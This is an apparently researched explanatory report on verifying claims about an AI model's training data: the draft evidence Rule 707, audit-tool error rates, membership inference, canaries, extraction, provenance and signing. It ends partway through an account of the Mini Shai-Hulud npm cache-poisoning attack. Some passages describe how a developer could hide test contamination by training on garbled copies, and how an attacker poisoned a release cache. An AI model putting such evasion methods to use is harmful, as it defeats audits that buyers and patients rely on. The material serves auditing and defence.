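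The draft published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as digital thermometers. Under an accompanying note, judges should consider whether an AI system's training data represented the population in the case, and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances.

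The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Furman counts three that supported the rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it.

Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, argued that it would stop parties from avoiding scrutiny by leaving out the expert. Some critics feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". The American Civil Liberties Union also wanted a rule. Its comment, as summarised by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, described police officers who testify that they used an investigative tool as trained, without knowing how it works. It wanted the rule to require an expert every time, partly because a tool's documentation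 often comes from the company that sells it.

The Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publishing the draft, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". It saw little evidence of a problem and thought existing rules could handle any that arose. It also warned that a party might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI and another to give an opinion based on it. One witness, whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched for cases in which a party offered conclusions from generative AI without an expert and found none.

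That search would have missed cases in which nobody objected or the judge wrote no opinion. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. Courts may not need an expert when software simply copies the contents of a phone, but she thought they should treat an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents differently.

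Lawyers' groups that usually oppose each other also criticised the draft. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said that the term "machine-generated" could cover everything from household appliances to mobile phones. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of large law firms and corporations, thought the draft was too permissive and wanted a presumption that machine opinions need an expert. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that the draft would give parties a reason to drop their experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

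Several critics also wanted standards written specifically for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and five other organisations argued that Rule 702 is about a person's knowledge and experience, while an AI system's reliability depends on factors such as the quality of its training data. The committee's papers say, however, that Rule 702 is flexible enough to cover an AI system trained on biased data. They also say that separate standards would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it.

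Courts have applied ordinary standards to experts who use software. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites Jackson v. Nuvasive, in which a federal court excluded an expert's valuation of patents because he could not explain how one of his tools calculated its scores and had not justified giving equal weight to another tool's inputs. In Matter of Weber, a New York case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. When the court asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, it got a different figure each time.

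### The revised draft and where it stands

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with Rule 707 for now. It had revised the draft in response to the comments, and the changes were large enough to need a new round of comment if the committee went ahead.

The revised draft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines, using a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. A party that intended to use AI evidence would have to give reasonable notice. It would ordinarily also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

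That exception would allow for systems that nobody can fully explain. According to the revised note, judges should usually exclude such a system's output, but could admit it if validation studies showed a low error rate. An article in the committee's papers supports this approach by citing the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether one would rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one with 100 safe flights and no guaranteed explanation. A good test record should also count for more than a plausible account of how the system works when the system is an audit tool.

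The revised note adds several factors for judges to consider that would also be useful to anyone buying a model. Judges should look at what records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opposing party has access to it, for example through a research licence.

The committee decided to discuss both AI drafts, including the one on deepfakes, with technologists and litigators in the autumn. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* records the arrangements for the October meeting in Boston. LCJ urged the participants to consider whether AI evidence that passes the admissibility test can be properly challenged at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The American Bar Association has called Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules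 Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360 attributes the wider project's difficulties to the slow pace of rulemaking, disagreement over how to define AI, and worries about the burden on litigators.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. As Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports, he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If ChatGPT were a person, the hearsay rule would generally keep that testimony out.

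His proposal would give courts a familiar framework without requiring a hearing on the science each time. But the evidence committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Hearsay exceptions also tend to depend on the circumstances of a statement, while the main question about an audit tool is how often it is wrong. If a developer ran the tool routinely on every dataset, it might argue that the results were business records. Under the current exception for such records, the hospital would then have to show that they were untrustworthy.

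### Five questions for an audit tool

Before relying on the audit tool, the hospital can ask the developer five questions drawn from existing case law, PCAST and the Rule 707 drafts.

Suppose the developer replies that it tested the tool on 400 notes, half written by clinicians and half by its own language model. The tool caught all 200 machine-written notes and wrongly flagged four of the clinicians' notes.

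| Question | The developer's answer | What should concern the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it on known cases? | Yes, on 400 notes | All the machine-written notes came from one model |
| What is its false-positive rate? | Zero, because it cleared none of the 200 machine-written notes | The sample is small, so the true rate could be above 1% |
| Who measured it? | The team that built it | The team wants a good result, and may have adjusted the tool using the same notes |
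| Can the other side rerun it? | No, the tool is confidential | The hospital cannot check the settings or the results |
| Did the developer apply it as validated? | Yes, with the same version of the tool | The test used full notes, but the clinics had removed names from the 40,000 |

What counts as a false positive depends on what the evidence is supposed to prove. The developer uses the tool to show that clinicians wrote the notes, so a false positive is a machine-written note that the tool classifies as human-written. If a patient used membership inference to show that her record was in the training data, a false positive would be a record that the test identified as training data but the developer had never used.

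A test that finds no errors in 200 attempts cannot confidently rule out an error rate of up to about 1.5%. If errors are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of 200 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. At that rate, if 3,000 of the 40,000 notes were machine-written, about 45 of them would have got through.

However, the errors may not be independent, which could matter much more. If all 3,000 came from a drafting program that the developer had never tested, the tool might clear nearly all of them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes an image classifier that seemed to have learned to recognise horses but was really detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse pictures. Similarly, the audit tool might have learned to identify machine-written notes by a full stop at the end, which the developer's own model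 would include but the clinics' software might not.

The hospital should also ask what happened to the false alarms. The tool wrongly flagged 2% of the clinicians' notes in the test, so it should flag about 800 of 40,000 notes even if clinicians wrote every one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would still flag 200. Yet the developer attests that it found no machine-written notes. Perhaps an engineer reviewed the flagged notes and decided they were genuine, or someone changed the settings until the flags disappeared.

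It matters who measured the error rate. When Daubert returned to the appeals court, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently or expressly for the lawsuit. A developer that tests its tool only when a buyer asks for reassurance has a similar incentive to stop once the result looks good. An outside tester would help, provided it chose the test notes and the developer had agreed in advance to publish the result.

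A rerun would be possible only if the developer kept the exact version of the tool, its settings, the hash of the file it read and the score for every note. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on Rule 707, proposed that judges treat such records as a precondition. He argued that assessing a system's conclusions may not be feasible unless the party offering them can identify the version that produced them and show that nobody has altered or removed the inputs.

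If the developer will not hand over the tool, the hospital can still run a small black-box study. It could take 150 triage notes from its own archive, written before clinicians had drafting software, and have the programs used at the three clinics write another 150. It would remove names the way the clinics did, shuffle the notes, and send them to the developer unlabeled. The developer would return the tool's verdicts without revealing how it works.

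If the tool cleared 30 of the 150 machine-written notes, its measured false-positive rate would be 20%, and we would expect it to miss about 600 of 3,000 such notes. The developer could still mention the audit in its attestation, but it would have to give that rate rather than say only that the tool had found nothing.

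## Can the finished model reveal what it was trained on?

The developer's audit tool reads the training data, which the hospital never sees. But the hospital gets the model, and a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. Researchers have tried for years to use that difference as evidence of what a model was trained on. Their tests work well on collections of documents and on text that its owner marked in advance, but poorly on a single ordinary document.

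### How membership inference works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a text is low when it gives the actual tokens high probabilities. Training reduces the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a patient's note is a hint that the developer trained on it. The simplest form of membership inference classifies any text with a loss below a set threshold as training data.

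Some text is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data. A phrase like "patient denies chest pain" is so common that any clinical model would have a low loss on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model trained in a similar way but without the text in question. If the hospital's model predicts a note much better than the reference model does, common wording is unlikely to be the only reason.

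The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, typically half trained with the text and half without it. The tester estimates how probable the target model's loss on the text would be in each group, then divides the probability for the group trained with the text by the probability for the other group. A high ratio suggests that the target model was trained on the text.

A test's true-positive rate is the share of training texts it detects, and its false-positive rate is the share of unused texts it wrongly flags as training data. A stricter threshold lowers both. AUC is a common summary of performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

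### Old articles and new ones

To measure these rates, researchers need texts they know were in the training data and texts they know were not. WikiMIA, a benchmark for such tests, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unused ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers then trained a simple classifier on the articles' word counts. The classifier detected 94.7% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. It had no access to the language model, so it could only have been telling old articles from new ones.

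Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison using open models whose developers had published the training order and snapshots from partway through training. For each snapshot, they compared text the model had already been trained on with text that came later in the order. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets did not differ systematically, and word-count classifiers did no better than guessing at telling them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than guessing, with a highest AUC of 0.513.

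Some newer attacks reportedly do much better. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned texts into multiple-choice questions and reported an average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-4o. For any such score, a buyer should check whether the texts used in training and those left out came from the same period and were equally easy to guess.

### What the strongest tests detect

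The poor results on fair comparisons might have reflected weak attacks, since few researchers can afford to train the many reference models a strong attack needs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They ran LiRA, with 128 reference models per attack, against models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model trained once on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose to 0.753 after one pass through a smaller dataset and to 0.797 after ten passes through the recommended amount.

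Hayes and colleagues also checked the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for a 140-million-parameter model, and 287 of them were not. Half of all the texts they tested were training data, so choosing 1,000 at random would have produced about 500 errors. LiRA did clearly better than guessing, but an author could hardly accuse a developer based on a test that is wrong about more than a quarter of the texts it rates most likely.

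*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most carefully controlled test so far. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the 50 billion tokens of training text. Their reference model was the institute's own, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, which is a closer match than any outside investigator would have.

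The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a statistic that allowed for random variation within each document. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

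Accusations would be even less reliable if few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 100,000 documents and the developer used 200 of them. At these rates, the test would correctly flag about eight documents and wrongly flag about 998.

Some kinds of text are easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, because the posts are short and often formulaic. Triage notes are also short and often formulaic. Text is also easier to detect when the model has seen it repeatedly. For scientific papers, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although each of the repeated groups contained only about 100 pairs. A developer that trained on its clinical notes several times during fine-tuning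 would therefore make them easier to detect.

### The missing comparison

In these experiments, the researchers knew what was in the training data and could train models without a chosen text. Someone testing a commercial model has neither advantage. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most membership tests are therefore unsound as proof. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the test would give the same result if the developer had left out this text and changed nothing else. To estimate it, the tester would have to retrain the model repeatedly without the text, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and the retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

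Testing the model on other unused texts can give the wrong false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which a model that was not trained on a certain text has, by chance, a loss of 0 on it in half of training runs and 1 in the other half. Its loss on every other unused text is always 1. If the tester counts any loss below 0.5 as proof of use, the true false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but testing on the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

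Some researchers reduce the date problem by comparing texts published just before and just after a model's cutoff, the date when the developer says it stopped collecting data. However, this tests only for data from around the cutoff. The developer may also have collected data from the source being tested much earlier, or added newer text later without changing the stated cutoff.

The objection applies most strongly when outsiders test a secret model. An auditor with the developer's data and enough computing power could train a close reference model. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained separately on the same data in a different order was almost as good a reference as the exact match.

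### Testing a collection

Weak evidence about single documents adds up over a collection. Dataset inference compares the model's predictions on a set of suspect texts with its predictions on similar texts that the developer never had. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the suspect texts were used in training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference, which an outsider could also do.

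However, adding documents does not correct a bad comparison. Most of the text inserted into OLMo came from scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. That general gain was nearly twice the extra gain from including a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, and neither had been inserted, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the developer had used the papers.

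Dataset inference was meant to let authors use unpublished drafts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that drafts differ in quality from finished work, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every page of her books from its data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" because of the reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him.

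This objection matters less for clinical notes, which nobody reviews or quotes online. Suppose the fourth clinic suspects that the developer trained on its 3,000 notes. If the clinic chose at random which notes to export, it could compare them with the notes it kept, and the two groups would differ only by chance. But if the clinic exported every note written before a certain date, the comparison would have the same flaw as WikiMIA.

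### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which the data's owner creates the randomness before releasing the data. For example, the owner can add a canary, which is a marker such as a random code hidden in a web page where only a crawler is likely to read it.

A clinic could generate 1,000 codes in the same format, add one chosen at random to the notes it exports, and keep the other 999 secret. Later it would rank all 1,000 codes by the model's loss on them, from lowest to highest. If the developer never trained on the notes, the clinic's choice could not have affected the model, so the chosen code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Treating first place as evidence of training therefore gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

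More generally, if the owner draws one marker from *N* equally likely variants and counts any of the top *k* places as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The clinic needs no reference model and no knowledge of the other training data, because it made the draw itself. If two separately drawn markers both came first, the rate would fall to one in a million. But if the clinic planted 1,000 markers in different files and reported only the best result, that result would prove nothing, since about one should come first by luck.

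The clinic would also have to convince others that it had not chosen the winning code afterwards, which it could do by publishing a commitment to the full list and the drawn code before exporting the notes. It must keep the code out of anything else the developer might collect. Even then, a first-place ranking shows that the marked notes, or a copy of them, reached the training data, but not who supplied them.

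A marker may fail to show up even if the developer used the notes. The developer's filters might delete it as meaningless text, or a single short code might have too little effect on the model to detect. The false-positive calculation doesn't measure how often this happens.

Watermarking spreads a similar signal throughout the text. A random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the data's owner produces text that slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will favour words from the same list. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect the effect with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. This could suit a publisher of machine-written text, but a clinic should not change the wording of medical records to make them traceable.

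### When the model repeats the text

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, in which a short prompt makes the model produce a long, exact passage. They estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If the prompt is "1 2 3 4", the reply "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. The opening of a news article has so many plausible continuations that a model would almost never produce the actual one by chance. Nobody can count them exactly, so this estimate is less precise than the one for a planted marker.

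A model's ability to summarise a book is much weaker evidence that it was trained on the book than its ability to reproduce a passage. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could have learned enough to do this from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

Researchers have extracted passages from books as well as articles. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues extracted book passages from models whose weights anyone can download. Open weights make the work easier because a tester can directly calculate the probability that the model will produce a passage, instead of sending the same prompt thousands of times.

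But most training text leaves no such trace. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified among its 1,000 most confident choices. Even for the easiest one, someone would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Extraction also doesn't show exactly which document the developer used. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. It then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. When it deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences. When it deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell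 to about 1%.

The researchers found a near-duplicate in the original data for every surviving sequence they looked up, and many of the sequences that survived the strictest filter were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that reproduces a page of a novel was therefore almost certainly trained on some version of that page, but the developer may have got the text from a fan site and never had the book.

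Liu and colleagues then trained models to reproduce text that was not in the training data. They fine-tuned existing models on many garbled copies of a passage, for example with about half of the tokens replaced at random. No copy matched the passage for more than a few tokens in a row, yet even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce the original. A dishonest developer could train a model on garbled copies of the hospital's acceptance test and truthfully report that a search for matching text had found nothing.

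### Traces of the training order

Models tend to retain recent training text better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another. The original developer measures how well the suspect model predicts examples from the developer's training record, then checks whether it predicts later examples better. If the developer shuffled its data at random and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation between training order and prediction quality is due to chance, and the developer can calculate exactly how improbable it is.

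The correlations are usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

They also seem to have caught a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of The Pile with duplicates removed. But the model's predictions followed the order of the version that still had them, and the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The mistake could have affected the results of researchers who study how training works, because the model is popular with them and they had no obvious reason to suspect an error. Kuditipudi and colleagues could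 discover it only because the training order was available.

If the hospital suspected that its developer had secretly started from another company's model, the other company could run the test privately on its own records. The developer could also use the test to support its binding claim by showing that the model's predictions follow the declared order. It would have to commit to this order before training, because afterwards it could arrange the examples to fit the predictions. But Liu and Sharma point out that a matching order does not rule out undeclared data, which is one reason some researchers want to check the training while it happens.

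### What a clean result is worth

The planted marker does best on the questions the hospital asked about the audit tool. Its false-positive rate can be calculated from how the codes were drawn, and anyone with the list of codes and access to the model can repeat the test. An ordinary membership test on a single note would have trouble meeting Daubert or PCAST's standards, because its published error rates come from other models and nobody can measure the rate for the model in question. Courts may also have better evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that the 2025 fair-use ruling on Anthropic's books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

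These methods are all better at showing that a developer used data than that it didn't. Suppose the hospital hides a randomly drawn marker in the acceptance-test items it sends the developer for filtering. If the marker later ranks first out of 1,000, the hospital has strong evidence against the developer's claim that it excluded the items. If it ranks 400th, the developer may have left the items out, or it may have deleted the marker and trained on the rest.

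Membership inference has the same limitation. Suppose the developer trained on 60 of the 300 test items, and membership inference performs as it did for OLMo, detecting 3.8% of used items at a false-positive rate of 1%. The hospital should expect about five positive results, compared with three if the developer had used none of the items. That difference is too small for the hospital to tell whether the items were used. It might be larger if the developer had repeated the items during fine-tuning, but a developer that wanted to hide them could paraphrase them first. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* finds that current tests depend heavily on exact wording and perform poorly on paraphrased text.

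Ruling out sources the hospital has not thought of is even harder. Shen and colleagues observe that it is very difficult to verify that a developer has reported all its data without knowing which texts to test for. The hospital could test for its own items and for the three clinics' notes, but it wouldn't think to test for notes from a fourth clinic it had never heard of.

None of these tests can support or refute a rights claim. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can tell from querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data. If the hospital's model reproduced one of the fourth clinic's notes word for word, the hospital would still have to ask the clinic whether it had agreed to share the note.

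## What does a digital signature on a dataset or model prove?

A valid signature on the developer's statement about its 40,000 notes would show the hospital which key or account signed it, and a transparency log entry would show that the statement existed by a certain date, but neither would prove that the statement is true.

Software companies have used signatures for much longer than AI developers, and have learned how much a signature doesn't prove. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious packages with genuine signed records that named the right project as their source.

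### How software signing works

People who install a program usually download a package built from source code. They want to know that the package came from the code they can read and that nobody added anything along the way. Sigstore, a free signing system that many open-source projects use, handles this in six steps.

1. A build platform, such as GitHub Actions, runs a list of instructions called a workflow. It also gives the workflow an identity token, a temporary credential that names the code repository and the workflow. This is often called an OIDC token, after the standard behind it.
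2. Signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The software writes a statement in a format called in-toto. The statement gives the hash of the finished package and lists what went into it, such as the version of the source code, the build platform and the settings.
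4. The software signs the statement and discards the secret key.
5. A transparency log records the signature and certificate, which shows that the signing happened before the certificate expired.
6. The user's software checks the package against the hash, the signature and the log, then applies the user's policy. A policy might accept a package only if the project's official workflow built it.

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, notes that the signed statement and the log together let any user of the software check it. Under the older method, a developer keeps one signing key for years, and CoSAI warns that an attacker who obtains it can sign malicious files. Using short-lived certificates leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who steals the identity token while a build is running can still get a certificate.

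Checking who signed a package is easy to neglect. Software that checks only for a valid signature will accept a package signed by a stranger. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that would apply a buyer's policy to every model or dataset before it enters the buyer's systems. The gate would admit the file, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. They have published a design and a test plan, but no results yet.

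### What isolation adds

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of graded requirements for software builds, compares a signed build record to an ingredient label with a tamper-evident seal. The comparison also shows the limits of signing, since a seal would not have corrected the wrong vitamin figures that US inspectors found on labels in 1994.

At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the record. According to SLSA (2026), this protects users against an impostor who registers a package under a plausible name, because the impostor cannot produce a record from the real project's repository. But anyone who can get code into the build may be able to influence the result.

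Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds, which involves three main rules:

- one build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build will use
- a build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, including the signing key
- a build must not be able to affect the environment of a later build

At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they have to trust the platform instead. GitHub's current route to Level 3 requires developers to use a shared workflow rather than write their own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

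Training has similar weak points. Developers often convert text to tokens once and reuse the stored tokens in many training runs. If an engineer running an experiment can write to that store, text from the experiment can end up in the hospital's model. A Level 3 training platform would prevent this. It would also record what each run loaded, and the run's own code would have no access to the signing key.

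### Signatures for models and datasets

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025. A model may consist of dozens of files, so the software hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. Someone who needs only some of the files can check just those. The format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), accepts either Sigstore's short-lived certificates or traditional keys.

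This kind of signature reveals any change made to the files between the publisher and the user. CoSAI treats this as the first of three levels of maturity. At the second level, each signature also refers to the models and other components that the new model was built from. At the third, the developer signs detailed statements about how it made the model, and the user's systems automatically check them against a policy.

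Most model signing is still at the first level. OpenSSF hopes to add details such as training data sources to OMS signatures, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls trusted provenance for machine learning "a future step". If the hospital received its model today with only a valid OMS signature, it would learn nothing about the training data.

CoSAI oversells signing when it writes that these tools make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If planted notes caused the hospital's model to misjudge an emergency, a signature would prove that the developer had released that exact file. That proof seems more likely to support the hospital's case against the developer than the developer's defense.

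Several formats can hold the missing information about data. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components), now have versions that cover models and datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published Data Provenance Standards with fields for a dataset's source, its licence and the location of any consent documents. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for authenticating photographs so that a model can carry a record of its origins. These formats make statements more specific and easier to compare, but a developer can fill in every field without checking that the information is correct.

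*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, which anyone may do, and it is not a standard. Under the scheme, a developer signs separate statements about the training data, the weights, any compressed version of the model, the computer that hosts it and each answer it gives. Each statement after the first contains the hash of the previous one, so a user could trace an answer back to the training data.

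The link between the data and the weights is the weakest in this chain, because the developer simply enters the hash of the training data statement in the statement about the weights. Supporting the claim that the weights were trained on that data takes evidence from the training run, such as hardware reports or replay checks.

### A signed statement for the clinical notes

Sharif uses a Merkle tree for the data. The developer hashes every note, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The signed statement contains the root. To prove later that a note was in the dataset, the developer reveals the hashes needed to recalculate the root from that note. For 40,000 notes, this takes at most 16 hashes, because 2¹⁶ is the first power of two above 40,000.

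This would let a patient confirm that a record was included, if the developer cooperated. It does not help much with the exclusion claim. A developer could sort the hashes before building the tree and show that a test item's hash is missing from where it would belong, but adding a single space to the item would change its hash and make the item seem absent. Sharif's design also omits the random text that stops outsiders from guessing short documents from their hashes. This matters for triage notes because a proof can reveal a neighbouring note's hash.

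The draft's sample statement sets the field "all_licensed" to "true" and includes a list of licence types and an audit date. It doesn't record who did the audit or what they read. The sample also lists 15 million documents and 1.2 trillion tokens, an average of 80,000 tokens per document, which is about the length of a short novel. A signature on these figures would verify even though they were invented for illustration.

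The hospital should ask for more specific fields. The following statement combines parts of Sharif's format and Tan and colleagues' list of training claims with the developer's custody log.

| Field | What the developer enters | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Triage notes, version 1, combined on 2 April, 40,000 notes | Whether the developer trained the model on this version |
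| Root hash | One hash covering every note | What happened to the notes before anyone hashed them |
| Inputs | Hashes and counts for three clinics' files (14,000, 12,500 and 13,500 notes), with each clinic's own signed statement | Whether the clinics' staff wrote the notes |
| Changes | Removal of names and duplicates, with software versions, counts before and after, and the location of the earlier files | Whether a filter also removed notes it should have kept |
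| Rights | The three agreements, their dates and permitted uses, and who read them | Whether each clinic had the right to agree |
| Exclusions | The search for the hospital's test items, its method and date, and the number of matches | Whether reworded items remain |
| Checks | Each audit tool's version, measured error rate, number of notes flagged and what reviewers decided | Whether the error rate holds for these notes |
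| Accepted without checking | Facts the developer took from the clinics, such as who wrote the notes | Whether those facts are true |
| Signer and date | The engineer who combined the files, with a log receipt | Whether someone else was using the engineer's account |

The right-hand column would be much the same under any signing technology. The statement is still far more useful than "all_licensed: true", because the hospital can learn from most entries what to inspect or whom to ask. If the hospital discovered that 3,000 notes came from a fourth clinic, it could identify the false entry and the person who signed it.

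### How many models and datasets carry signatures

Developers have been slow to sign models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits, or recorded changes, to models on Hugging Face during 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Even a valid signature covered only one change, so a model could contain both signed and unsigned work.

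On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed verification, mostly because keys were expired or missing. On Docker Hub, which offers its own signing tool but does not require it, only 1% of items were signed, and all of those signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that rules increase the number of signatures and good tools improve their quality. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing.

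The figures for AI have probably improved since 2023. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted OMS. Dataset signing is further behind. When OpenSSF released its model-signing software, it described signatures for datasets as a next step. A talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) showed how to extend the method to datasets.

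If AI developers behave like the software developers in the study, few will sign their datasets until a hosting site or a large buyer requires it. The hospital can require signed datasets, at least for the model it is buying.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

TanStack is a collection of free software libraries for building web applications. Developers install them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker used TanStack's own release process to publish malware on npm, in a campaign that became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account of events that Tanner Linsley of TanStack published the same day.

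The attacker got in through a workflow that measured the size of packages. When a stranger proposes a change to a project, GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running the stranger's code. TanStack's workflow used a setting that skipped this approval and ran the code inside the project's security context. The workflow's author gave it read-only permissions to make it safe, but these did not stop it from writing to the project's cache.

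On 10 May the attacker copied a TanStack repository and renamed the copy to make it harder for maintainers to find. The next morning the attacker proposed a change called "WIP: simplify history build". The workflow ran the proposed code, which filled the cache with malicious files under the exact name that TanStack's release workflow would look for. GitHub saved the cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.

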